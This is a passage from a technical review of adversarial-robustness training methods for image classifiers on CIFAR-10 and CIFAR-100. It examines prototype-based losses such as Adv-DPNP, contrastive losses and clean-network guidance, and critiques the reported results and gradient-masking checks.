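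Fixed lengths also reduce the risk of the gradient masking that affected the MMC loss. If $s = 15$, ten class vectors are spread as far apart as possible, and the features lie exactly on the correct one, each wrong class would still have a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which is far too large for the computer to round to zero.

Mygdalis and Pitas (2022), in *Hyperspherical class prototypes for adversarial robustness*, use spheres differently, giving each class its own sphere in the latent space with the prototype at its centre. Training pushes the features of a class inside its sphere, close to the centre and far from the centres of other classes. This again promotes compactness and separation, but it doesn't limit how far a perturbation can move the features, so by itself it has the same weakness as the MMC loss.

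*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) lists hypersphere embedding among the additions researchers have used to improve adversarial training. In the comparison below, it lowered both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy by less than a percentage point and lowered clean accuracy.

### The Adv-DPNP loss

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues designed a method called adversarially trained deep positive-negative prototypes (Adv-DPNP). An image's positive prototype is the prototype of its own class. Each prototype's negative prototype is the nearest prototype from another class.

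The prototypes double as the weight vectors of a linear head, so the vectors that attract the features also decide the class. All have the same length $\alpha$, set to 40, and the network gives class $j$ the probability

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\exp(c_j \cdot f(x)/\alpha)}{\sum_k \exp(c_k \cdot f(x)/\alpha)}.$$

Because the prototypes all have the same length, the class with the highest score is also the class with the nearest prototype. Unlike hypersphere embedding, Adv-DPNP doesn't fix the length of the features. The published algorithm also rescales the prototypes only once per pass through the training data, so they can drift off the sphere during the roughly 390 weight updates between rescalings.

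The first part of the loss is cross-entropy plus a pull towards the correct prototype, in the form of the centre loss:

$$L_{\text{DPP}}(x, y) = \text{CE}(x, y) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{DPP}}}{2}\,\|f(x) - c_y\|^2.$$

Although the weight $\lambda_{\text{DPP}}$ is only 0.1 on CIFAR-10, features far from their prototype respond mainly to the pull. The gradient of the pull with respect to the features has length $0.1 \times \|f - c_y\|$, which is 3 at a distance of 30. The corresponding gradient of the cross-entropy term can't be longer than 2, since it is the difference between a vector of length 1 and an average of such vectors. The prototypes have a fixed length, which prevents the useless solution in which they all shrink to zero.

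The next part pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival $c_j^{\text{neg}}$. With $M$ classes, and with $i$ running over the entries of the vectors, it is

$$L_{\text{DNP}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_i \sqrt{\big|c_{j,i} - c^{\text{neg}}_{j,i}\big|}.$$

The square root makes the push stronger as the gap $g$ between two prototypes shrinks. The derivative of $\sqrt{g}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{g})$, which equals 5 at a gap of 0.01 and 0.5 at a gap of 1, so the push is ten times as strong at the smaller gap. Suppose two CIFAR-10 prototypes are each other's nearest rival. With a weight of 0.1 on this term, a learning rate of 0.1 and everything else in the training switched off, a single step moves each of them as follows.

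| Gap in one entry | Each prototype moves by | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.002 |

The small gap triples while the large one hardly changes. But such small gaps are rare by the end of training, when neighbouring prototypes are about 59 apart, which means they typically differ by 2.6 in each of their 512 entries.

The last part, like the second term in TRADES, compares the network's output on the clean image $x$ with its output on the perturbed image $\tilde{x}$:

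$$L_{\text{DFA}}(x, \tilde{x}) = \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big).$$

The complete loss is

$$L = \lambda_{\text{DNP}}L_{\text{DNP}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_{\text{DFA}}L_{\text{DFA}} + L_{\text{DPP}}^{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{DPP}}^{\text{adv}}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the images, and the last two terms are $L_{\text{DPP}}$ for the clean and the perturbed version of an image.

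On CIFAR-10 the consistency weight $\lambda_{\text{DFA}}$ is 2. On CIFAR-100 all three weights are larger, at 0.3 for the pull, 3 for the repulsion and 2.4 for consistency.

### Which images move the prototypes

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues worry that perturbed images would pull the prototypes away from the true centres of their classes, so they split training into two branches. The clean branch updates both the feature extractor and the prototypes, while the adversarial branch updates only the feature extractor, training it to bring the features of perturbed images to the prototypes.

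Their algorithm doesn't quite match this description. It leaves the adversarial version of $L_{\text{DPP}}$ out of the prototype update but includes the consistency term, which depends on the perturbed image. Differentiating that term through the perturbed image's scores gives a gradient for prototype $j$ of

$$\big(p_j(\tilde{x}) - p_j(x)\big)\,\frac{f(\tilde{x})}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose an attack on an image of a cat lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises that of "dog" from 0.1 to 0.6. The consistency term then moves the cat prototype towards the perturbed features and the dog prototype away from them, each in proportion to the 0.5 change in probability. Its weight in the total loss is $\lambda_{\text{DFA}}/2 = 1$. The algorithm does stop cross-entropy on the perturbed image from updating the prototypes. That term would have moved the cat and dog prototypes in proportion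 to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.35$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 = 0.3$, respectively. For this image, the consistency term, which the algorithm doesn't block, therefore affects the prototypes more than the blocked cross-entropy term would have.

The lock still has some effect, because it stops perturbed features from pulling directly on their own prototype, and that pull can be stronger than either of these terms. But if the experiments followed the algorithm as printed, adversarial images helped place the prototypes. The code may have blocked this path even though the printed algorithm doesn't show it. Even with a complete lock, perturbed images would influence the prototypes indirectly, since they change the feature extractor and therefore the features of clean images.

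The paper doesn't compare locked prototypes with unlocked ones, so there is no measurement of what the two branches contribute.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 110 passes through the data and tested each network at the usual budget of 8/255. The comparison includes MART, a 2020 variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. The figures come from the paper's first version, published in April 2025. A revised version adds SVHN and more attacks.

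| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.39% | 0.00% | 76.24% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

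Adv-DPNP has the highest clean accuracy of the robust networks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also has the highest robust accuracy, although it beats TRADES by only 18 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, hypersphere embedding and MART are more robust.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.61 points, and Adv-DPNP regained 0.85 of them, or about 8%. On CIFAR-100, it regained 1.86 of the 18.33 points lost, or about 10%. The per-image budgets of Balaji and colleagues recovered between a third and a half of the loss but lowered robust accuracy, whereas Adv-DPNP raised it slightly. Improving both measures is harder, since many methods can raise one by lowering the other.

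Adv-DPNP also had the highest robust accuracy at smaller perturbation budgets, but the size of its lead varied. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it led adversarial training by 0.49 points at 2/255, 0.50 at 4/255, 0.19 at 6/255 and 0.98 at 8/255. There is no obvious reason for the lead to shrink and then grow fivefold between 6/255 and 8/255, so some of the 0.98 may be due to chance.

Adv-DPNP's largest gain came against a type of attack that wasn't used in training, which limits the sum of all changes to pixel values (the $\ell_1$ norm) to 2,000 stored levels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.11% for Adv-DPNP, 52.39% for MART and 51.04% for adversarial training. However, this test used only PGD, and the attack may have been weak, because even the network with standard training kept 40.77% accuracy. Under a PGD attack that limits the overall length of the perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm), the same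 network's accuracy was 0.04%, and Adv-DPNP's lead over adversarial training was 0.41 points.

### Whether the prototypes caused the gain

Plain adversarial training uses only perturbed images. Adv-DPNP also uses the clean version of every image and adds the consistency term. Either change could affect clean accuracy, even without prototypes.

Yang and colleagues also used clean and perturbed versions of each image when they tested robust self-training without new images, and their results indicate roughly how large this effect is. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.6 points, a range that includes Adv-DPNP's gain of 0.85. Robust accuracy fell by two to four points, whereas it rose by one point with Adv-DPNP. The consistency term might explain that difference, since TRADES, which relies on such a term, was 0.8 points more robust than adversarial training in the comparison above.

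A direct test would train the network with the same loss but with the weights for the pull and the repulsion set to zero. If clean accuracy stayed at 84.6%, the prototypes would have contributed nothing to it. The first version of the paper reports neither this run nor any other ablation (a run that leaves out one component to see what it contributes). The results therefore support the training method as a whole, but don't show whether the prototypes helped.

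The comparison with TRADES also depends on the weight given to TRADES's stability term. Adv-DPNP's clean accuracy is more than three points higher, but TRADES ran with a weight of 6, which favours robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the weight from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 1.0. If the same trade-off held here, TRADES with a lower weight would have about 83.5% clean and 48.0% robust accuracy. Adv-DPNP would still be ahead on both, but its lead in clean accuracy would shrink to about one point.

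Tuning may have helped too. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues chose the weights of their own loss in a small search on each dataset, but ran the other methods with the settings recommended in their original papers. They don't say which images they used for the search. A similar search for TRADES or hypersphere embedding might have narrowed the gap. The settings for hypersphere embedding in particular may not suit a ResNet-18, because the method's clean accuracy fell so far on CIFAR-10.

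Each figure also comes without repeated runs or error bars. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the images usually differ somewhat in accuracy, and a single run can't show by how much. Even the randomness of the attack alone changes the results. The paper lists Adv-DPNP's CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD as 53.68% in one place and 53.33% in another, with the same budget and step size. AutoAttack is likely to vary less, but this 0.35-point difference is twice the lead over TRADES.

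Results for ordinary adversarial training vary even more between papers. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the figures from Pang and colleagues' tests of SCORE, from Wang, Liu and colleagues, and from the table above differ by up to 1.3 points in clean accuracy and almost 1.7 in robust accuracy. Adv-DPNP's gains on CIFAR-10 are smaller than these differences, but a one-point gain within a single study can still be real because the networks share more of their settings. The nearly two-point gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is the least likely to be due to chance.

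### Why near-maximal separation adds so little robustness

Adv-DPNP's geometric terms are meant to spread the class prototypes apart, and the trained prototypes come within about a degree of the maximum separation. When ten vectors are as far apart as possible, the angle between any two is $\arccos(-1/9)$, or 96.4 degrees. With 100 vectors it is $\arccos(-1/99)$, or 90.6 degrees. The average angle between a prototype and its nearest neighbor was 95.3 degrees on CIFAR-10 and 89.9 degrees on CIFAR-100.

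Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also measured compactness as the scatter of features within classes divided by the scatter between classes. A lower ratio means tighter classes relative to their separation. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 ratios for clean and PGD-attacked images, along with robust accuracy.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Angle to nearest rival | Relative scatter, clean | Relative scatter, attacked | AutoAttack |
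|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.2° | 0.029 | 0.597 | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 73.9° | 0.082 | 0.161 | 48.20% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 83.4° | 0.139 | 0.271 | 47.29% |
| TRADES | 80.3° | 0.156 | 0.254 | 49.00% |
| MART | 70.7° | 0.099 | 0.189 | 48.18% |
| Adv-DPNP | 95.3° | 0.059 | 0.084 | 49.18% |

Neither the tightness of the classes nor the angle between them predicts robustness. Standard training gives the tightest classes on clean images and wider angles than ordinary adversarial training, yet it has no robust accuracy. TRADES has looser classes than adversarial training, both on clean images and under attack, but is more robust. On CIFAR-100, the angle between a class vector and its nearest neighbor is 67.8 degrees for MART, the smallest among the robust networks, and 89.9 degrees for Adv-DPNP, yet MART is slightly more robust.

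Wide angles are easy to get in a space with 512 dimensions, where two random directions are usually within a few degrees of a right angle. If ten prototypes were placed at random, with no knowledge of the images, each would typically be about 86 degrees from its nearest neighbor. With 100 prototypes, the angle would be about 84 degrees. Adversarial training produces smaller angles, probably because similar classes such as cats and dogs share many features. The repulsion term widens the angles, but if the network computes similar features for a cat and a dog, moving their prototypes apart doesn't make those features any less similar.

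The wide angles between prototypes would help only if features also lay close to their prototypes, and they don't seem to. The paper reports the distance from a prototype to its nearest rival, divided by the average distance from that class's features to the prototype. For clean CIFAR-10 images this ratio averaged 1.68, so a typical feature vector is about 60% as far from its prototype as the nearest rival is. This is more than half, so the clusters are far from tight. With prototypes of length 40, the nearest rival is about 59 away and the typical feature vector about 35.

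Most of these images are still classified correctly, because a feature vector can be far from its prototype without being near another prototype. For example, it may point in the right direction but be too short. A vector that points exactly at its prototype lies 0.74 times its own length from the boundary with the nearest other prototype.

| Length of feature vector | Distance to own prototype | Distance to the boundary |
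|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 35 | 3.7 |

The last vector in the table is as far from its prototype as the typical CIFAR-10 image. An attack needs to move it by only 3.7 to change the class, although the prototypes are 59 apart. It isn't clear from the published ratio whether the features are too short or scattered sideways. The network's design may be one obstacle, because no entry of the feature vector in a standard ResNet-18 can be negative. Prototypes more than 90 degrees apart must have some negative entries, so the features can't match all of them exactly.

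Under PGD, the typical distance rose only from about 60% to 62% of the distance to the nearest rival, but accuracy was 31 points lower than on clean images. Small movements were evidently enough to move many images across a decision boundary, even though they barely change an average over a whole class.

Here too, a margin $m$ protects an image only against perturbations of size up to $m/L$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the network magnifies changes. With the prototype conformity loss, the network could inflate $m$ by enlarging the whole latent space, and fixing the length of the prototypes prevents this. But $L$ still depends on what the feature extractor has learned from perturbed images, and Adv-DPNP generates these from the same 50,000 photographs and with the same ten-step PGD as ordinary adversarial training. The experiments with generated images suggest that limited data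 is the main reason for the loss of accuracy. If so, moving the prototypes can't make up for the missing data, and gains of about a point are roughly what one would expect.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits with a two-number feature vector so they could plot the latent space. With Adv-DPNP, the clusters are visibly narrower and further apart than with adversarial training, and perturbed digits stay close to the prototypes. The plots show the clustering that the method is meant to produce, but adversarial training reduces clean accuracy only slightly on digits anyway.

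### Checks for gradient masking

Given the record of earlier prototype defences, Adv-DPNP's robust accuracy needs as much scrutiny as its clean accuracy. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues ran most of the usual checks:

- *More steps.* Going from 20 to 500 steps of PGD lowered accuracy from 53.33% to 52.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.80% to 30.24% on CIFAR-100.
- *More restarts.* With 20 random starting points instead of one, a 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 53.25% to 52.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.76% to 30.31% on CIFAR-100.
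- *Larger budgets.* Accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, and PGD eventually fooled the network on every image. FGSM, which should be weaker, was weaker.
- *The method's own loss.* PGD on the full Adv-DPNP loss gave 53.39% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.68% for PGD on cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 30.74% and 30.80%.

The MMC network and the one trained with the prototype conformity loss had passed several of these checks before AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to zero or nearly zero. Attacking the method's own loss has the same weakness as attacking the MMC loss, because the pull term doesn't direct the attack towards a wrong class.

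AutoAttack provides better evidence. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD by 4.5 points for Adv-DPNP, 4.6 for ordinary adversarial training and 4.2 for TRADES. If the prototypes were misleading PGD, the drop for Adv-DPNP should be much larger than for the others. Adv-DPNP also has an ordinary linear head with one score per class, so AutoAttack optimizes the right objective, which it did not do for DUCAT's dummy classes.

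The choice of attack matters more on CIFAR-100. Under PGD, Adv-DPNP was the most robust of the six networks and led adversarial training by 1.6 points. Under AutoAttack, that lead shrank to 0.4 points and Adv-DPNP came third. Its accuracy was 5.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is close to the 5.1-point drop for TRADES and doesn't suggest masking. Still, a comparison based on PGD alone would have exaggerated the benefit.

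The method's designers ran all of these tests themselves and did not try feature matching, which imitates the internal features of an image from another class. Such an attack could lower the 49.18% somewhat, but a drop to zero would be surprising, because the network learned from PGD images throughout its training and behaves under AutoAttack like other adversarially trained networks.

### One centre per class or several

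Adv-DPNP and hypersphere embedding assume that one vector can represent a class. Hu, Wang and colleagues dispute this in *MC-SNN*. They argue that existing methods, with or without adversarial training, produce a single centre for each class in the layer of output scores, while real classes may have several dense regions. The class "dog" in CIFAR-10, for instance, includes close-ups of faces as well as whole animals on grass. A loss that pulls all of these images to one point trains the feature extractor to discard the differences between them, which could use up capacity or cause overfitting. Hu, Wang and colleagues therefore give their network several centres per class.

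The argument fits the loose clusters that Adv-DPNP produced, but so do the other explanations for them. Giving each class several prototypes also complicates the boundary between classes, and showing that the extra prototypes help would require the same ablations. Hu and colleagues use a stochastic network, which makes random choices when it processes an image. Their method needs extra care in testing because randomised defences did poorly in Croce and Hein's tests.

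Other methods drop the prototypes and compare images directly with each other. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning* (2026), for example, aligns the features of clean and perturbed images and uses a contrastive loss to cluster them tightly. The shape of a class's cluster can then depend on the images, because its features don't all have to reach a fixed point.

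## Contrastive losses and guidance from a clean model

Adv-DPNP gave all images of a class the same target in the latent space and regained about a tenth of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. Contrastive losses instead compare images with each other, and they mostly raised robust accuracy. Guidance methods, which train a network to copy what a cleanly trained network computes for the same image, recovered much more clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100.

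### The triplet loss

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, first looked at where attacks move the features. In a network with standard training, perturbed trucks that the network mistook for birds landed in the middle of the bird cluster. After adversarial training, most of them still lay inside it. Mao and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares three images: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class and a negative $n$ from another class. It is

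$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \alpha\big),$$

where $D$ is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine between two feature vectors. The loss is zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin $\alpha$. The anchor is a perturbed image and the other two are clean. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) had proposed a triplet loss with perturbed anchors a few months earlier.

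Suppose the anchor is a perturbed cat whose cosine is 0.8 with a clean cat, 0.7 with a dog and 0.1 with a truck, and the margin is 0.2. With the dog as the negative, the loss is 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.1. With the truck, the sum is negative, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the triplet. Mao and colleagues therefore use the closest image of another class in the current batch as the negative. Using random negatives instead lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.21% to 81.02%, and accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts from 50.03% to 45.55%.

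Ordinary adversarial training had 87.14% clean accuracy and 45.21% under the same attack, so the triplet loss gained almost five points of robustness and lost about one point of clean accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, the gain is smaller, with 47.41% for the triplet loss and 44.04% for adversarial training. TRADES has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy there. Linear interpolation between adversarial training and TRADES gives about 47.8% robust accuracy at the triplet loss's clean accuracy of 86.21%. The triplet loss is slightly below that, so it seems to move along the existing trade-off curve.

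The clean figures are also noisy. When Mao and colleagues chose the negative from 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 candidates, clean accuracy was 86.38%, 88.32%, 86.71% and 87.45%, respectively. A two-point spread without any trend suggests that a one-point difference between single runs means little. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, clean accuracy fell more, from 44.77% to 40.89%, while accuracy under PGD with restarts rose only from 19.25% to 20.47%.

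### The supervised contrastive loss

A triplet contains one positive and one negative. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced a loss that compares the anchor with many images of its own class and many of other classes at once. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, adapted it to adversarial training by adding a perturbed version of every image to the batch. The positives $P$ of an anchor are its own perturbed or clean counterpart and all other images of its class, clean and perturbed. The negatives $N$ are all images of other classes. If $s_k$ is the cosine between the anchor's features and those of image $k$, the loss for the anchor is

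$$L_{\text{SCL}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\log\frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in P \cup N} e^{s_k/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$, which Bui and colleagues set to 0.07, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. The calculation for the perturbed cat above, with one positive and two negatives, is as follows.

| Image | Cosine with the anchor | $e^{s/\tau}$, relative to the cat | Share of the total |
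|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat (positive) | 0.8 | 1 | 80.7% |
| Dog (negative) | 0.7 | 0.240 | 19.3% |
| Truck (negative) | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.004% |

The loss is $-\log 0.807 = 0.21$. If a stronger attack swapped the cosines of the cat and the dog, the cat's share would fall to 19.3% and the loss would rise to 1.64. The loss pushes each negative away in proportion to its share, so it pushes the dog about 5,300 times as hard as the truck. It therefore emphasises difficult negatives automatically, without the search that the triplet loss requires.

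### How averaging the positives produces a prototype

The supervised contrastive loss contains no prototypes, but one appears when its terms are rearranged. Let $u$ be the anchor's feature vector and $u_k$ that of image $k$, all rescaled to length 1, so that $s_k = u \cdot u_k$. The denominator is the same for every positive, and averaging the numerators gives

$$L_{\text{SCL}} = -\frac{u \cdot m}{\tau} + \log\sum_{k \in P \cup N} e^{u \cdot u_k/\tau}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} u_p.$$

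The first term pulls the anchor towards $m$, the mean of the positives, which is a class prototype recomputed for every batch. For example, two positives whose cosines with the anchor are 0.8 and 0.6 pull exactly as hard as a single point whose inner product with the anchor is 0.7.

The second term still uses individual images. If the images of each class $j$ all had the same features $c_j$, and every class contributed $n$ images, the loss would become

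$$-\log\frac{e^{u \cdot c_y/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot c_j/\tau}} + \log n.$$

Apart from the constant $\log n$, this is the hypersphere embedding loss with no margin and a scale of $1/0.07 \approx 14.3$, close to the typical 15. The two losses differ less as the classes become tighter.

In loose classes, a nearby image of the wrong class matters more than its class mean would suggest. Two dog images with cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 contribute about 36 times as much to the sum as two at the average of 0.5. A contrastive loss therefore responds to the individual dog image that resembles a cat. But its pull towards a single mean still assumes that one point can represent a class, which Hu and colleagues dispute.

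Bui and colleagues recognised a further problem with this pull: an attack may move one dog towards "cat" and another towards "shark". Their preferred version keeps a positive only if the network currently assigns it to the same class as the anchor, and a negative only if the network wrongly assigns it to that class. By the end of training, this left 11 positives and 14 negatives on average, compared with 26 and 229 with all images. Robust accuracy rose from 40.9% to 42.0%, a difference of 11 images out of 1,000 tested. Removing distant negatives can't change much, since the loss already gives them almost no weight.

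### Whether the contrastive loss shifts the curve

Bui and colleagues add the contrastive loss to two other terms, cross-entropy on clean and perturbed images and a KL term like the one in TRADES. The next table lists clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-20, a small network. The CIFAR-100 test used a perturbation budget of only 0.01, or about 2.6 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

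| Dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% / 36.1% | 76.1% / 36.3% | 75.5% / 42.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.7% / 25.7% | 59.0% / 25.7% | 59.0% / 31.9% |

The contrastive loss lowered clean accuracy by two to three points compared with adversarial training and raised robust accuracy by about six. Bui and colleagues varied the size of the training perturbations for the competing methods to see whether these could reach the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. At equal clean accuracy, the contrastive method's robust accuracy was about five points higher, which is good evidence that it improves the trade-off, at least for this small network.

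With a simpler loss that omits the KL term and the cross-entropy on clean images, a ResNet-18 reached 85.02% clean and 50.31% robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and a WideResNet reached 87.70% and 52.80%. The ResNet-18 scored higher than Adv-DPNP, which had 84.63% and 49.18%, but the results come from different papers. As seen earlier, the reported accuracy of ordinary adversarial training varies by more than a point between papers.

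Bui and colleagues attribute the gain to a lower ratio of distances within classes to distances between classes. Adversarial training shrinks both distances, and the contrastive loss is meant to keep the classes apart. Lower ratios went with higher robust accuracy across their networks and attack strengths. However, a successful attack raises the ratio by moving features into another class, so the correlation doesn't show that a lower ratio causes robustness. Similar measurements on Adv-DPNP showed no such pattern across methods.

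### Pre-training without labels

Contrastive learning can also use unlabelled images. It makes positives by randomly cropping, recolouring or blurring the anchor image, and treats every other image as a negative. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of these negatives share the anchor's class, so the loss pushes images of cats away from other images of cats. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) argues that this leaves smaller gaps between classes and makes networks easier to attack. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) describes the supervised contrastive loss as one remedy, since the labels identify these false negatives.

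Another approach keeps the images unlabelled but adds adversarial perturbations. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2020 with a method called ACL, described in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. It makes two altered copies of each image, $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{x}^+$, and perturbs each to raise the contrastive loss $\ell$. It then trains the feature extractor on

$$\ell(\tilde{x}, \tilde{x}^+) + \ell(\tilde{x}+\delta,\; \tilde{x}^+ + \delta^+).$$

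Adversarial contrastive learning trains the extractor to give similar features to two views of an image, with and without an attack. Labels are used only during fine-tuning, which adds a classification head. Standard linear fine-tuning freezes the extractor and trains a linear head on clean images. Adversarial linear fine-tuning also freezes the extractor but trains the head on perturbed images. Adversarial full fine-tuning updates the whole network on perturbed images.

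In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues asked whether robustness survives finetuning. The results below include their method, AdvCL, along with ACL and two later variants. DynACL changes the strength of the random alterations during training, and DynACL-AIR adds a further regularisation term. Fang, He and colleagues (2025), in *3SAT*, collected these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is listed first, then AutoAttack accuracy.

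| Pre-training | Frozen extractor, clean images | Frozen extractor, perturbed images | Whole network, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.32% / 37.62% | 76.57% / 40.91% | 82.11% / 49.46% |
| AdvCL | 73.23% / 37.46% | 73.15% / 37.28% | 82.31% / 48.58% |
| DynACL | 77.41% / 45.04% | 72.87% / 45.72% | 81.84% / 50.54% |
| DynACL-AIR | 78.08% / 45.17% | 77.42% / 46.01% | 82.14% / 50.60% |

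Much of the robustness remains when only the head is trained on labels, even without perturbed images. But all four methods need adversarial training of the whole network to match ordinary adversarial training on labelled images. Even then, their clean accuracy is about 82%, below the 83.78% that ordinary adversarial training reached in the earlier comparison, although DynACL-AIR is 2.4 points more robust. DynACL-AIR also beats the TRADES network there by 0.8 and 1.6 points, which may be a small improvement in the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. It still does little for clean accuracy, which is generally above 90% after contrastive pre-training without attacks.

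Pre-training also requires heavy computation, taking 29 hours on a single graphics card for DynACL and 105 for AdvCL. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* proposes training on a subset of images to save time. The search for this subset needs no labels and aims to minimise the distance between the features of clean images and those of their perturbed versions.

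Fang and colleagues claim far better results for their method, 3SAT. It does not crop or recolour the images used for adversarial training, and it gradually increases the weight of that training over 1,000 passes through the data. After full fine-tuning, they report 93.55% clean and 66.79% robust accuracy. If correct, this would nearly remove the loss of clean accuracy. But it would also make a ResNet-18 better on both measures than the much larger WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images (91.12% and 63.35%). With the extractor frozen, 3SAT's robust accuracy was at most 54.81%, so 25 passes of fine-tuning would have to add another 12 points. The other methods gained about 5 to 11 points from the same step, but they ended near 50%. AutoAttack overestimated DUCAT's robustness by a factor of two, so a result this far from all others needs an independent attack and a repeated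 training run before it counts as evidence.

### Copying the scores of a clean network

Guidance methods start from the observation that a network with standard training already classifies clean images well. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train a robust network to reproduce the clean network's scores, also called logits. The clean network $s$ receives the unmodified image and the robust network $r$ receives the perturbed one:

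$$L_{\text{LBGAT}} = \text{MSE}\big(r(x_{\text{adv}}),\, s(x)\big) + \text{CE}\big(s(x),\, y\big).$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores. The two networks train together, so the clean network can learn scores that the robust one can copy. Only the robust network is used after training.

Suppose the clean network scores a photograph of a dog as 6 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and −3 for "truck". The robust network sees the perturbed photograph and outputs 3, 5 and −3. The squared differences are 9, 1 and 0, so the loss, their mean, is about 3.3. To reduce it, the robust network must raise "dog" and slightly lower "cat", while keeping it well above "truck". An ordinary label gives both wrong classes a target probability of zero, whereas the clean network's scores also indicate that this dog looks more like a cat than a truck.

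Cui and colleagues believe that these relations between classes cause the improvement. Their evidence is that adding cross-entropy with the correct label to the robust network's loss lowered its accuracy under PGD from 57.55% to 55.50% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. But graded targets can also reduce overfitting regardless of the relations they express, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

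The table compares the method with TRADES on the same kind of WideResNet, again listing clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second. The perturbation budget was 0.031, just under 8/255. The guidance can also replace the label term in TRADES. In both methods, the weight applies to the stability term.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% / 48.11% | 62.37% / 22.24% |
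| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% / 52.64% | 56.50% / 26.87% |
| Guidance, weight 0 | 88.22% / 52.86% | 70.03% / 27.05% |
| Guidance, weight 6 | 81.98% / 53.14% | 60.43% / 29.34% |

Guidance with weight 0 improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was almost as high as that of TRADES with weight 1, and its robust accuracy was nearly five points higher. On CIFAR-100, it had higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES with weight 1 or 6. A network with standard training had 78.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. TRADES with weight 6 was 22 points below that, while guidance was 9 points below it at about the same robust accuracy. Guidance therefore recovered about 60% of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 30% on CIFAR-10.

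Raising the weight to 6 only moves the network along its new trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points and raised robust accuracy by just 0.3 points.

The robust network with weight 0 trains only on perturbed images, yet its clean accuracy is high. Its targets come from clean images, and the features it learns for perturbed images evidently work for clean ones too. Sharing most weights between the two networks lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.03% to 64.89% and robust accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%.

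### Keeping the features of a clean network

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, apply guidance directly in the latent space. Their method, ARREST, has three parts:

- *Adversarial fine-tuning.* Training starts from a network with standard training and continues on perturbed images for 20 passes through the data.
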